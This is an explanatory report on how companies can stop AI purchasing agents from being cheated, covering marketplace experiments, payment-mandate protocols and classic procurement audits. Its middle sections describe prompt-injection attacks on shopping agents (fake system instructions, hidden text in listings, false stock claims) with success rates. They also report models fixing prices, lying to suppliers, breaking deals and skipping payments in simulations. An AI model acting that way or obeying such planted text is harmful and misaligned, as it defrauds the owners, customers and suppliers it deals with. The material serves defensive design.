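This habit costs nothing when all the offers are equally good. But suppose the company in the earlier example approves a second printer. The first printer quotes $4,000 for the brochures within a second, and the second quotes $2,500 a minute later. An agent that takes the first offer overpays by $1,500, even though neither printer lied to it.

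In another test, businesses added manipulative text to their own descriptions. Two of the tactics were prompt injections, passages written to look like instructions to the AI.

| Tactic | Example from the restaurant market |
|---|---|
| False authority | Claims of a Michelin listing and an award nomination |
| False popularity | "50,000+ satisfied customers" and invented reviews |
| Fear | A warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants |
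| Basic prompt injection | A fake system instruction to always choose this restaurant |
| Strong prompt injection | A fake emergency notice that rivals have closed or are under investigation |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash also resisted most of them, though strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business.

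GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the leading models seem to have become harder to manipulate by 2025. A company that runs its agent on a small model to save money may not get that benefit. An agent that resists manipulation may also fail to compare prices, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it ignored the false claims but still took the first offer. Bansal and colleagues tested no models from 2026, which may be less likely to take the first offer.

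An allowlist on the card would stop a stranger from using prompt injection to get paid, but an approved seller, or an intruder in its account, could still use prompt injection to take orders away from the other four sellers.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, it used Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could check suppliers' prices in a web browser. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in this phase.

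The experiment is a poor test of dishonest sellers. Anthropic explains that Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler in the first phase without revealing this to the agent, Claudius. In the second phase, Claudius was given no way to pay suppliers so that it would always check with a person before buying. Most of the people who tried to trick it were customers.

A supplier could use their tricks too. One employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted to name Claudius's AI manager "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive. A dishonest printing firm could tell an agent that someone at the agent's company had already agreed to a higher price.

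The AI manager, Seymour Cash, was a weak safeguard. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. A company that uses a second agent to review its purchasing agent's payments would have the same problem if both ran on the same model.

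Fixed procedures worked better. Claudius had instructions to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. This led to higher prices and longer waiting times, but more realistic estimates.

Wall Street Journal reporters then tried the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A card restricted to snack and drink wholesalers would probably have declined the console and the fish, no matter how persuasive the reporters were.

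Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where AI agents choose the suppliers and Andon's staff can help with orders. By June 2026 the company had moved on to AI-run stores and cafes, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). The records of these businesses could eventually show how often real suppliers cheat AI buyers.

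### Fraudulent suppliers in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs tests agents against dishonest suppliers in a simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and paying daily fees. Some suppliers are adversarial, and some deliveries come late or fail. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so paying a fraudulent wholesaler lowers the agent's score.

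Newer models have not always been better at avoiding fraud. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". An allowlist would have stopped that payment unless the wholesaler was already approved.

Opus 4.8 was also a weaker negotiator, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 got. Weak negotiation could cost a real company more than the occasional scam, because it affects every order and even honest suppliers have no reason to refuse the extra money.

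A change in training may be one cause. Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 no longer lied or sought power as earlier models had, though it still fixed prices. The training that helped Opus 4.7 resist dishonest suppliers may therefore also have made it more dishonest.

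Andon Labs suggests that the model's forgetting was another cause. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent has to compress its record of earlier events. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and compressed its record more than twice as often. An agent that lost its note of a failed delivery might order from the same supplier again.

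Opus 4.8 did much better on a lower reasoning setting but still scored below Opus 4.7, so forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the result. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a separate record of each supplier's late deliveries and disputed charges instead of relying on the agent's memory.

The next model, Claude Fable 5, finished below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The one after it, Opus 5, reached a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is roughly 18% of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make in a year. The comparison is rough because TechRepublic says the record came from a competition between models, which may have held down prices.

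Project Vend and the Opus 5 record suggest that models have become better at running a business. They don't show that the models lose less to fraud. A final balance also depends on pricing, stock and customers, so an agent could set a record while paying a few fraudulent suppliers.

### Whether an AI buyer would take a bribe

Human buyers take kickbacks because they can spend them. An AI agent usually has no bank account, so a seller would have to offer it something else, such as the promise of a good review of its work or extra computing time. The seller could also pay a commission to the company that runs the agent, which could then instruct the agent to favour that seller.

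No well-known experiment tests how a purchasing agent responds to an offer of this kind, though researchers publish so many tests of agents that a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. There also seems to be no documented case of a real agent accepting such an offer. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that AI buyers are honest, because companies have used agents as buyers for only a short time, and the human kickback schemes described earlier ran for years before anyone exposed them.

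Existing market simulations can't show whether an agent would betray its owner, because the agent has nothing to gain from doing so. In Vending-Bench, the agent's goal is to increase the business's balance, so any money a supplier paid into that balance would be a discount for the owner. Bansal and colleagues note that customers in Magentic Marketplace lose money through their agents' mistakes, not through conflicting incentives.

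Researchers could test directly whether an agent takes bribes by offering it the same brochures from two printers, one charging $2,500 and the other charging $4,000 but offering the agent a side benefit. They could then remove the benefit and see whether the agent still chose the more expensive printer. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether an agent that overpaid was bribed or careless.

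*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) comes closer by measuring whether agents protect the people they represent when dealing with others. In one example, an agent sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000. When a buyer asks for the seller's minimum, the agent reveals it. The benchmark also covers agents that give in on price under pressure, and it penalizes agents that refuse reasonable requests from the people they represent, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

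A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by telling the printer that it has $4,000 to spend on a job worth $2,500. The owner would lose $1,500, as in the kickback scheme, but the agent would gain nothing. An agent that reveals its owner's limits this way is indiscreet, but it wouldn't necessarily accept a bribe.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) applies the legal duties of human agents to AI. It describes a shopping agent whose provider has a deal that favours a more expensive seller and perhaps pays the provider a commission. The agent buys from that seller at a price below the user's maximum, and the user may never learn that the product was available for less.

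This example is hypothetical, but it would not require a corrupt model, only an agent that obeys its operator (the company that runs it) over the user whose money it spends. The paper cites experiments in which language models given conflicting instructions sometimes followed the operator's over the user's. Before giving an agent a card, the budget owner should therefore find out whether the agent's operator earns money from any of the approved sellers.

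### Price-fixing between AI sellers

Language models have colluded in simulations, but with competing sellers and for their owners' profit. In Vending-Bench Arena, a multi-model version of the test, each agent runs its own vending machine and can email its rivals. The July 2026 runs used Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models wrote to each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices after learning that they would compete on the same San Francisco street.

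GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. The models were paying $1.50 a bottle, so each would have made at least 65 cents on a sale. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a one-cent cut could win Sol most of its rivals' sales. TechRepublic counts 11 broken truces for Opus 5 across all runs, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

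Some models are more willing to collude than others. In five Arena runs reported in June, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in July also shows that a company can't assume a new model will behave as well as its developer's previous one.

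The table compares price-fixing with a kickback to a purchasing agent.

| | Price-fixing between sellers | Kickback to a buyer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who colludes | Competing sellers | A seller and the agent |
| Who overpays | The sellers' customers | The agent's owner |
| Effect on the agent's owner | More profit, if the deal holds | A loss |
| Does the agent pursue its owner's profit? | Yes | No |

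A model that fixes prices breaks the law to increase its owner's profit, whereas taking a kickback would reduce that profit. The simulations are therefore a reason to worry about how AI agents treat customers and suppliers, but they don't show that agents would betray their owners. One kind of misconduct also doesn't predict another very well. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so.

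Price-fixing is still a danger to a company with an allowlist, because its approved sellers may use AI agents to set their prices. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to collude and then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. If two approved printers did the same, a $2,500 job would cost about $3,350 from either one. The purchasing agent could compare their quotes and find nothing unusual. A quote from a printer outside the list would be more independent.

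The models also lied when buying. Fable 5 told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less, and Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes too. Such lies may save the owner money, but they can damage the owner's relationship with a supplier. They also make the agent's messages unreliable as evidence that it compared prices, so an employee checking a purchase should ask to see the original quotes.

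These results are limited evidence about real purchases because the models were sometimes aware that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 often was, and Fable 5 at one point reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The July runs also had almost no oversight. Agents could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action. Agents might behave better if they expected someone to intervene, since Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because of the possible consequences.

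### When a person tells the agent to cheat

A dishonest employee doesn't have to bribe an agent that already follows his instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments on this kind of obedience. Participants had an incentive to cheat on tasks that they delegated to either machines or other people.

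*Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the study, found that people requested more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal or train it with examples than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. This was true whether they chose to delegate or had to. A manager might likewise find it easier to tell an agent to "keep the printer happy" than to order it to pay a false invoice.

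In the experiments with language models, people didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. The main difference was that machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

A human clerk who receives such an instruction might refuse or report it, but an agent that replaces the clerk may carry it out without telling anyone. In the drum case, DiNoto needed the accounting department to believe his false records. A manager who instructs the paying agent directly might not need false records, unless someone else reviews the payments.

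The machines in the study cheated because their users asked them to, so the study doesn't show that a bribed agent would act against its user's wishes. In a company, though, the employee who instructs the agent often isn't the budget owner, and the agent can harm the owner by doing what the employee asks.

Köbis and colleagues reduced the cheating by adding rules that specifically prohibited it for the task, but the rules usually didn't eliminate it. For a purchasing agent, such a rule might forbid paying for goods that the warehouse has no record of receiving. Someone other than the employee who places the orders should control the rule, as with the allowlist.

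## Signed mandates that name the items as well as the seller

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a buyer restrict what an agent buys as well as whom it pays, using digitally signed records called mandates. A mandate can name the products, the quantities and a maximum total. It can't set a maximum price for each product, and it contains no proof of delivery.

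Few companies could rely on AP2 yet. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*. The current version, 0.2, came out in April 2026 and added support for purchases an agent makes while the user is away. Unlike a card allowlist, AP2 also needs the seller to take part.

### How an agent buys with mandates

Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes later in the week. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps:

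1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits on the purchase without fixing its details.
2. An approval screen, for example in a wallet app, shows the employee these limits. She confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the app signs the mandates. The screen must run on ordinary software, not a language model.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and prices.
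4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which accept that particular checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds her card, checks the payment mandate and releases a token to pay for the purchase.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

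Both closed mandates contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's signed checkout. If the merchant raised the price after step 4, the hash would no longer match and the checks would fail. However, Aviv and colleagues note that AP2 doesn't change how card networks and issuers process a payment. The over-capture margins described earlier might therefore still apply.

If the employee is present when the cart is ready, she approves the finished cart herself, and the agent doesn't need open mandates.

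### What each mandate can restrict

The table combines the rules in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate*.

| | Payment mandate | Checkout mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Allowed payees | Allowed merchants |
| Money | Range for each payment and a total budget | No limit |
| Goods | No limit | Allowed products and their quantities |
| Repeat purchases | How often the agent may pay, and how many times | No limit |
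| Who checks it | Credential provider, card network (if involved) and merchant's payment processor | Merchant |

The budget and the rule on repeat purchases together limit how much a seller can overcharge. Suppose a mandate lets the agent pay the printer once a month, up to 12 times, with a maximum of $4,000 per order and a total budget of $30,000, enough for 12 orders at the honest price of $2,500. If the printer charges $4,000 each time, the first seven orders cost $28,000, and the eighth fails because it would exceed the budget. By then the printer has overcharged by $10,500, but the problem is at least noticeable because the budget runs out five months early.

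The rule on goods compares product IDs, which are often the seller's own stock codes. In one of AP2's examples, the user will accept either red or blue shoes, plus one pair of socks. A cart fails if it contains both pairs of shoes or lacks the socks.

If applied honestly, this rule would stop the printer from billing for 8,000 brochures when the mandate allows 5,000, but not from charging $0.80 apiece for 5,000 brochures worth $0.50 each. It also wouldn't reveal whether the printer used cheaper paper, because the stock code would stay the same.

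### A $199 pair of shoes

AP2's fullest example is an order for one pair of gold women's sneakers from a shop called Demo Merchant. The user sets a $200 limit, and the merchant signs a checkout for $199.

| Check | Limit the user signed | Merchant's checkout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Pass |
| Product | Gold sneakers, women's size 9 | Gold sneakers, women's size 9 | Pass |
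| Quantity | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Total | $0 to $200 | $199 | Pass |

Suppose the fair price is $120. The user overpays by $79, or about 66%, and every check still passes. The product ID and quantity don't depend on the price, and the only price check compares $199 with $200.

A lower ceiling would help. When an order contains a single product, the ceiling and the fixed quantity together limit the unit price. A ceiling of $125 would block the $199 checkout, and a ceiling of $2,500 on 5,000 brochures caps the price at $0.50 each. But this works only if the buyer knows the fair price before signing, and buyers who fall for overbilling usually don't know it.

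The ceiling is also looser when the agent may choose between products. If the mandate accepts either a $120 pair or a $190 pair, the ceiling has to be at least $190. The merchant could then charge $190 for the cheaper pair.

### When the merchant is the cheat

As of August 2026, AP2 still relied on the merchant to check whether its own cart fits the user's limits on goods. The merchant can delegate this check to its payment processor, but the merchant hires that processor.

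Suppose Demo Merchant sells the sneakers for $120 and adds a $79 shoe-care kit nobody asked for. An honest merchant's software would reject this cart because the mandate allows only the sneakers, but a dishonest merchant can skip the check. The credential provider then sees an allowed payee and a total of $199, so it releases the payment. AP2 normally keeps the shopping list from the credential provider to protect the user's privacy, so a company that pays this way learns no more about the goods than an issuer does in an ordinary authorization.

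The agent must also sign for the cart, so the buyer has a chance to stop the sale. AP2 suggests that ordinary software could inspect a closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. If the buyer's company controls that software, it can apply the rule on goods itself instead of trusting the merchant.

In AP2, one company can also fill several roles, so a merchant can run its own payment processor and even act as the credential provider. It would then check both mandates for its own sale, and the only outside check would come from a card network, if one took part. A budget owner should therefore choose a credential provider independent of the sellers.

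A merchant that adds the care kit leaves evidence, because it has signed a checkout that includes the kit and the user has signed a mandate that doesn't allow it. In a dispute, the card network could compare the two. If the merchant instead overcharges for the sneakers, the checkout doesn't conflict with the mandate as long as the price is within the $200 limit the user signed.

Signatures help even less if the signer is the thief. In the drum case, DiNoto could have signed a mandate for drums he knew would never arrive, and the records would have shown that Company 1 authorized the purchase. As with the allowlist, someone other than the signer should have final approval over the mandates.

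A corrupted agent could also try to use one open mandate for two purchases, spending up to $400 despite the $200 limit. AP2 makes the agent's ordinary software responsible for preventing this. Credential providers and payment processors may reject the second purchase, but they don't have to.

### Adding a price rule or proof of delivery

Version 0.2 has no limit on unit prices and no proof of delivery. The merchant's receipt gives an order number and records that the merchant accepted the order. A merchant that never ships the shoes can issue the same receipt as an honest one, so the buyer still needs an independent record that the goods arrived.

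AP2 lets other developers add new limits if they give each one a name, a data format and a method for checking it. A company could use this to set a maximum of $0.50 per brochure.

The new limit would work only with sellers that support it. Software that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failed. This is safe, but it would stop the agent from buying on its own from most sellers. The merchant might also end up checking its own prices, as it now checks its own goods. The credential provider could check unit prices only if the buyer shared the list of items with it.

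### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Mastercard's chief digital officer announced it in March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), and described it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized.

The specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), is a draft. For purchases that an agent makes alone, it has three layers:

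| Signer | What the signature covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | The user's identity and card | About a year |
| User | Limits on what the agent may buy | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent | The final purchase | About five minutes |

The agent's layer has a payment part, which goes to the card network, and a checkout part, which goes to the merchant, much as in AP2.

Users can limit the amount, the merchants and the items, but Mastercard lists only the amount, payee and merchant as limits that software enforces. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included for information. A user who asked for a particular brand might therefore receive another without any check failing.

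In one of the specification's examples, a user asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. If a fair price for both is $200, the shop could charge $290 and stay within the limit. Fourez says the record gives everyone a clear audit trail if there is a dispute. That would help a user who was charged $350 or whose agent bought from another shop, but it would be little help to the user who paid $290, because the trail would show that she had authorized the charge. The specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes.

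### How a seller's text can mislead the agent

A seller can put hidden instructions or false claims in the descriptions an agent reads before it fills the cart, as in Microsoft's simulated marketplace. The agent may then pick a worse offer, and everyone can still sign it correctly. The signatures protect the cart from later changes but don't show why the agent chose the offer.

Google expects some of these attacks to succeed. It designed AP2 on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that every agent is a potential attacker, so it relies on the mandates to limit the loss. In the shoe example the limit is $200, which still allows a $79 overpayment.

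Three security studies from 2026 tested such attacks. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on AP2's original design using Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash model. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes ten times under normal conditions and ten times with hidden instructions in a product's description. The agent never favoured an irrelevant product in the normal trials, but it ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials with hidden instructions. In six of those, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted.

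In another ten trials, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data out of the agent and succeeded twice. Debi and colleagues propose filtering outside text and checking sensitive actions with separate software, but they didn't test either defence. Their samples are also small. An attack that works 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten trials.

### An agent that asks for too much authority

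Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 more broadly. They listed 48 threats and scored each by averaging a standard rating of software severity with a rating of the risks specific to AI agents, both out of ten. They then multiplied the average by 0.97, because researchers had demonstrated the attacks but nobody had yet seen them used on real systems. For text that misleads an agent before it signs, the score is:

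(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

Eight of the 48 threats scored high (7 or more) in at least one type of AP2 system. The scores rank the threats by judgement and don't measure how often an attack would work.

One of the study's five demonstrations shows how a seller can loosen a mandate's limits. A user wants a camera for no more than $50. After reading the seller's terms, the agent concludes that the purchase may need a larger budget, so it drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. A second agent should notice the difference, but an earlier change to its instructions has made it too lenient. The user trusts the explanation and approves the mandate, and the seller charges $80 for the same camera.

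This is worse than the shoe example in one respect, because the seller influenced the limit meant to constrain it, whereas the user chose the $200 ceiling for the shoes. Aviv and colleagues recommend that nothing a seller writes should raise a ceiling or remove a restriction. The approval screen should show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction, and reject a ceiling above the user's own limit. They also built a scanner that checks an AP2 system for such weaknesses.

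Marketplaces also create a gap in the records, because a mandate can name the marketplace without naming the independent seller that supplied the item and set the price. A card allowlist that includes Amazon has the same problem, and signing the mandate doesn't solve it.

### Attacks on Google's sample agent

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) report the largest set of measurements in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They attacked Google's sample code for version 0.2 with text that a dishonest seller could put in its listings. They also designed a defence called A-VIP, which is not part of AP2.

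| What the seller's text changes | Model | Success rate | What A-VIP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looks up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% | Blocks the lookup |
| The items, price or payee in the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | Blocks the cart |
| Which of two genuine offers the agent picks | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | Asks the user to confirm, if there is no budget |

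The first two attacks give the agent instructions, which a model can learn not to follow. The third only makes a factual claim, for example that the cheaper product is out of stock, and the agent draws its own conclusion. This attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another company, so training may be able to prevent it.

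A newer model isn't necessarily safer. The third attack worked only 23.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the older of the two models in the table. Louck and colleagues improved the wording of their attacks over several rounds, and the table shows the rates from the last round. A persistent attacker could achieve these rates, but an ordinary seller's exaggerations would probably work less often.

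The sample agent used in the attack handles purchases that a user approves in person, and it creates mandates with no limits. Google's other sample agent, which handles purchases made while the user is away, sets allowed payees and an amount range. A company that copied the first agent would get valid signatures but depend on an employee to notice a bad cart.

A-VIP records each offer when the agent sees it and compares the cart with that record. It rejects a cart if a price has changed, an item wasn't on display, the quantity is too high, the total doesn't add up or the money would go to a different seller. These checks stop the attack on the cart. A separate safeguard stops the attack on payment details by tying the lookup to the logged-in user, so the agent can't request another user's details. Louck and colleagues report that neither defence blocked any legitimate purchases. The same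 team designed the attacks and the defences, so an independent test would be useful.

In the shoe example, A-VIP would reject a $199 checkout if the listing had shown $120, but accept it if the listing had shown $199 from the start. Louck and colleagues explain that nothing in the mandates shows whether the original price was fair.

The third attack is harder to stop because the cart matches a real listing. A-VIP can only prompt the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products, and it skips the prompt if the user has set a budget. A user with a $200 budget would get no warning if a false claim about stock led the agent to switch from a $120 pair to a $199 pair. Naming the exact product in an open mandate would prevent the switch, as long as someone other than the seller checks the cart.

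## Price checks, delivery checks and audits

A signed mandate can record what a buyer agreed to pay, but it can't show that the price was fair or that the goods arrived. A company has to check these separately, for example by comparing prices, counting deliveries and auditing records. Field studies in Argentine hospitals and Indonesian villages suggest that such checks reduce overspending, though neither study involved payment cards.

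| Control | What it catches | What it needs | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way match | Bills for more than the company ordered or received | An honest record of what arrived | An insider who controls the order and the receipt |
| Independent usage log | Bills for digital services nobody used | A log that the seller and the agent can't edit | An insider who runs up pointless usage |
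| Price comparison | Inflated prices for common goods | Prices from independent sources | Sellers who fix prices, or an insider who picks the quotes |
| Audit | Missing goods and false records | Access to the goods and the files | An auditor who takes bribes |
| Tip line | Schemes that other people notice | A recipient outside the scheme | An insider who receives the reports |
| Card dispute | Missing goods and wrong amounts | Proof and a prompt complaint | An insider who confirms the delivery |

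### The three-way match

A three-way match compares the order, the record of receipt and the invoice before payment. If an agent orders 5,000 brochures at $0.50 each, the match compares that order with a warehouse worker's count of the delivery and the printer's invoice.

| What happens | Order | Receipt | Invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sale | 5,000 at $0.50 | 5,000 | 5,000 at $0.50 | Pass |
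| Printer bills for extra brochures | 5,000 at $0.50 | 5,000 | 8,000 at $0.50 | Fail |
| Printer delivers too few | 5,000 at $0.50 | 3,000 | 5,000 at $0.50 | Fail |
| Printer raises the price after the order | 5,000 at $0.50 | 5,000 | 5,000 at $0.80 | Fail |
| Order already contains an inflated price | 5,000 at $0.80 | 5,000 | 5,000 at $0.80 | Pass |
| Insider orders 8,000 and signs for 8,000, but 5,000 arrive | 8,000 at $0.50 | 8,000 | 8,000 at $0.50 | Pass |

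The match catches a printer that cheats alone after taking the order. It can't detect an inflated price that the buyer has already accepted, because all three records show the same price.

In the last row, the company pays $4,000 for $2,500 of brochures and every number matches. The fraud works only if the insider can write both the order and the receipt. A warehouse worker who counted the boxes would record 5,000, and the match would fail. The insider would then have to recruit her, which would cost another share of the money and add another person who might talk.

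If one person orders the goods, confirms their arrival and approves the invoice, all three records depend on that person's word. DiNoto certified invoices for drums he had ordered himself. An agent that does all three jobs creates the same weakness, even if it is honest. The printer could deliver 3,000 brochures and email the agent that all 5,000 had arrived, and the agent might record 5,000 as received based on the email alone. A courier's tracking number would be slightly better evidence, but it shows only that a parcel arrived, not how many brochures were in it.

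Cards complicate the match because a seller may charge the card before the goods arrive, so the company discovers any shortage only after it has paid. The company could instead ask the printer to charge on delivery, and set its authorization server to decline the charge unless the warehouse has recorded the goods. The server should be able to look up that record within the two-second window.

Comparing the approved and final amounts, as Stripe suggests, can't replace the match because it doesn't check what was received. If a supplier charges for a full order but ships only half, the two amounts still agree and the comparison misses the shortage.

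### Usage logs for digital services

The company needs its own record of the cloud computing it used, because there is no physical delivery to count. It can route the agent's requests through a server that logs each one, or record when its rented machines start and stop.

Suppose the log shows 2,000 machine-hours in a month. At the agreed $0.50 an hour, the company owes $1,000. If the cloud provider bills for 2,600 hours, the company can dispute the extra $300. The company compares the bill with the order and the log, just as it compared the brochure bill with the order and the warehouse receipt.

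The provider's usage page can't replace the log, because the provider could inflate both the page and the bill. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. Even a perfect log can't show whether the usage was worthwhile. An insider who wanted to help the provider could leave machines running all weekend, and the hours billed would still match the log.

For software that charges per user, the company can compare the number of accounts it pays for with the number of people who log in. If it pays for 50 accounts and only 12 people use them, it may not have a case against the seller, but it has a reason to ask who approved the contract. The company can't use logs to count a language model's hidden reasoning tokens, and the token audits described earlier only partly solve that problem.

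### Price comparisons in Buenos Aires hospitals

In 1996, the city of Buenos Aires had 33 public hospitals, and each bought supplies through its own head of purchasing. Schargrodsky, Mera and Weinschelbaum (2000), in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina*, describe how the city's health department began to monitor what the hospitals paid. From September, the hospitals had to report the prices they paid for a set of products. From October, the department regularly sent the results to all of them and pointed out which hospitals had paid the most and the least.

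Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked the prices of basic supplies that are nearly identical across sellers. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of the crackdown, then rose again but stayed 10% below their pre-crackdown level.

According to Schargrodsky and colleagues, prices began to drop as soon as the department asked for the figures, before it had sent out any comparisons. The hospitals therefore can't have saved money only by learning about cheaper suppliers. The heads of purchasing apparently either took fewer bribes or worked harder once they knew someone was watching, but the price data don't show which.

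Some of the 15% drop in prices could have had a cause other than the policy. This was not a randomized experiment, and because the policy covered all the city's hospitals at once, there was no similar group without monitoring to compare them with. The records begin in August 1996, only a month before the policy, so they give little indication of whether prices were already falling.

The method would carry over best to ordinary goods such as paper and printer ink. A company with several offices could compare what each one pays, as the health department did. A company with one agent would need quotes from other sellers. Software the agent can't control should collect those quotes, because a corrupted agent could choose expensive ones to make the approved seller look cheap.

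For brochures made to order, the company can ask other printers to quote for the same specification. It should keep repeating the comparison, because a third of the initial fall in prices in Buenos Aires later disappeared.

### Audits of Indonesian village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomized experiment on whether audits reduce theft, covering 608 villages in East and Central Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, and a local team bought the materials and hired the workers. Like the printer in the earlier example, suppliers could inflate the prices or quantities on their receipts and pay kickbacks to village officials.

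Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly chose some areas where every village in the study would be audited. After receiving their funding but before construction began, the villages learned that they would be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

To measure theft, Olken sent separate teams to villages in both groups after construction:

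1. Engineers dug ten holes in each road, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the layers to estimate how much material the road contained.
2. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and recent buyers.
3. Workers reported their wages and hours.
4. Olken calculated what the road should have cost and compared this with what the village said it had spent.

Some sand blows away or sinks into the ground even when nobody steals any. Olken therefore built four short test roads and measured the materials before and after construction, so that he could allow for normal losses.

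| Gap between reported and estimated spending | Usual 4% chance of an audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Gap in prices | −1.8% | −1.6% |
| Gap in quantities | 27.6% | 20.7% |

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. Two other statistical methods gave reductions of 7.6 and 4.8 points, and the 4.8-point result could be due to chance. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, all three methods gave reductions of about nine points. He warns that the overall level of missing spending depends on his allowance for normal losses, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the 27.7% figure.

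A price comparison would have found almost none of the theft in these villages, because they reported normal prices for materials that never went into the roads. Olken suggests that thieves preferred to inflate quantities because a monitor can easily look up the price of gravel. A dishonest printer that expects a price check has the same reason to bill for brochures it never delivered, so a company needs to check both prices and deliveries.

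Almost a fifth of the spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were breaches of procedure. For example, 28% of villages had too little proof that materials had arrived. Missing receipts are suspicious but don't prove theft, and the auditors rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution.

Some officials may also have switched to giving jobs to relatives, which the auditors didn't check. In villages that faced an audit, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Similarly, a manager who can no longer approve fake deliveries might start sending real orders to a friend's company.

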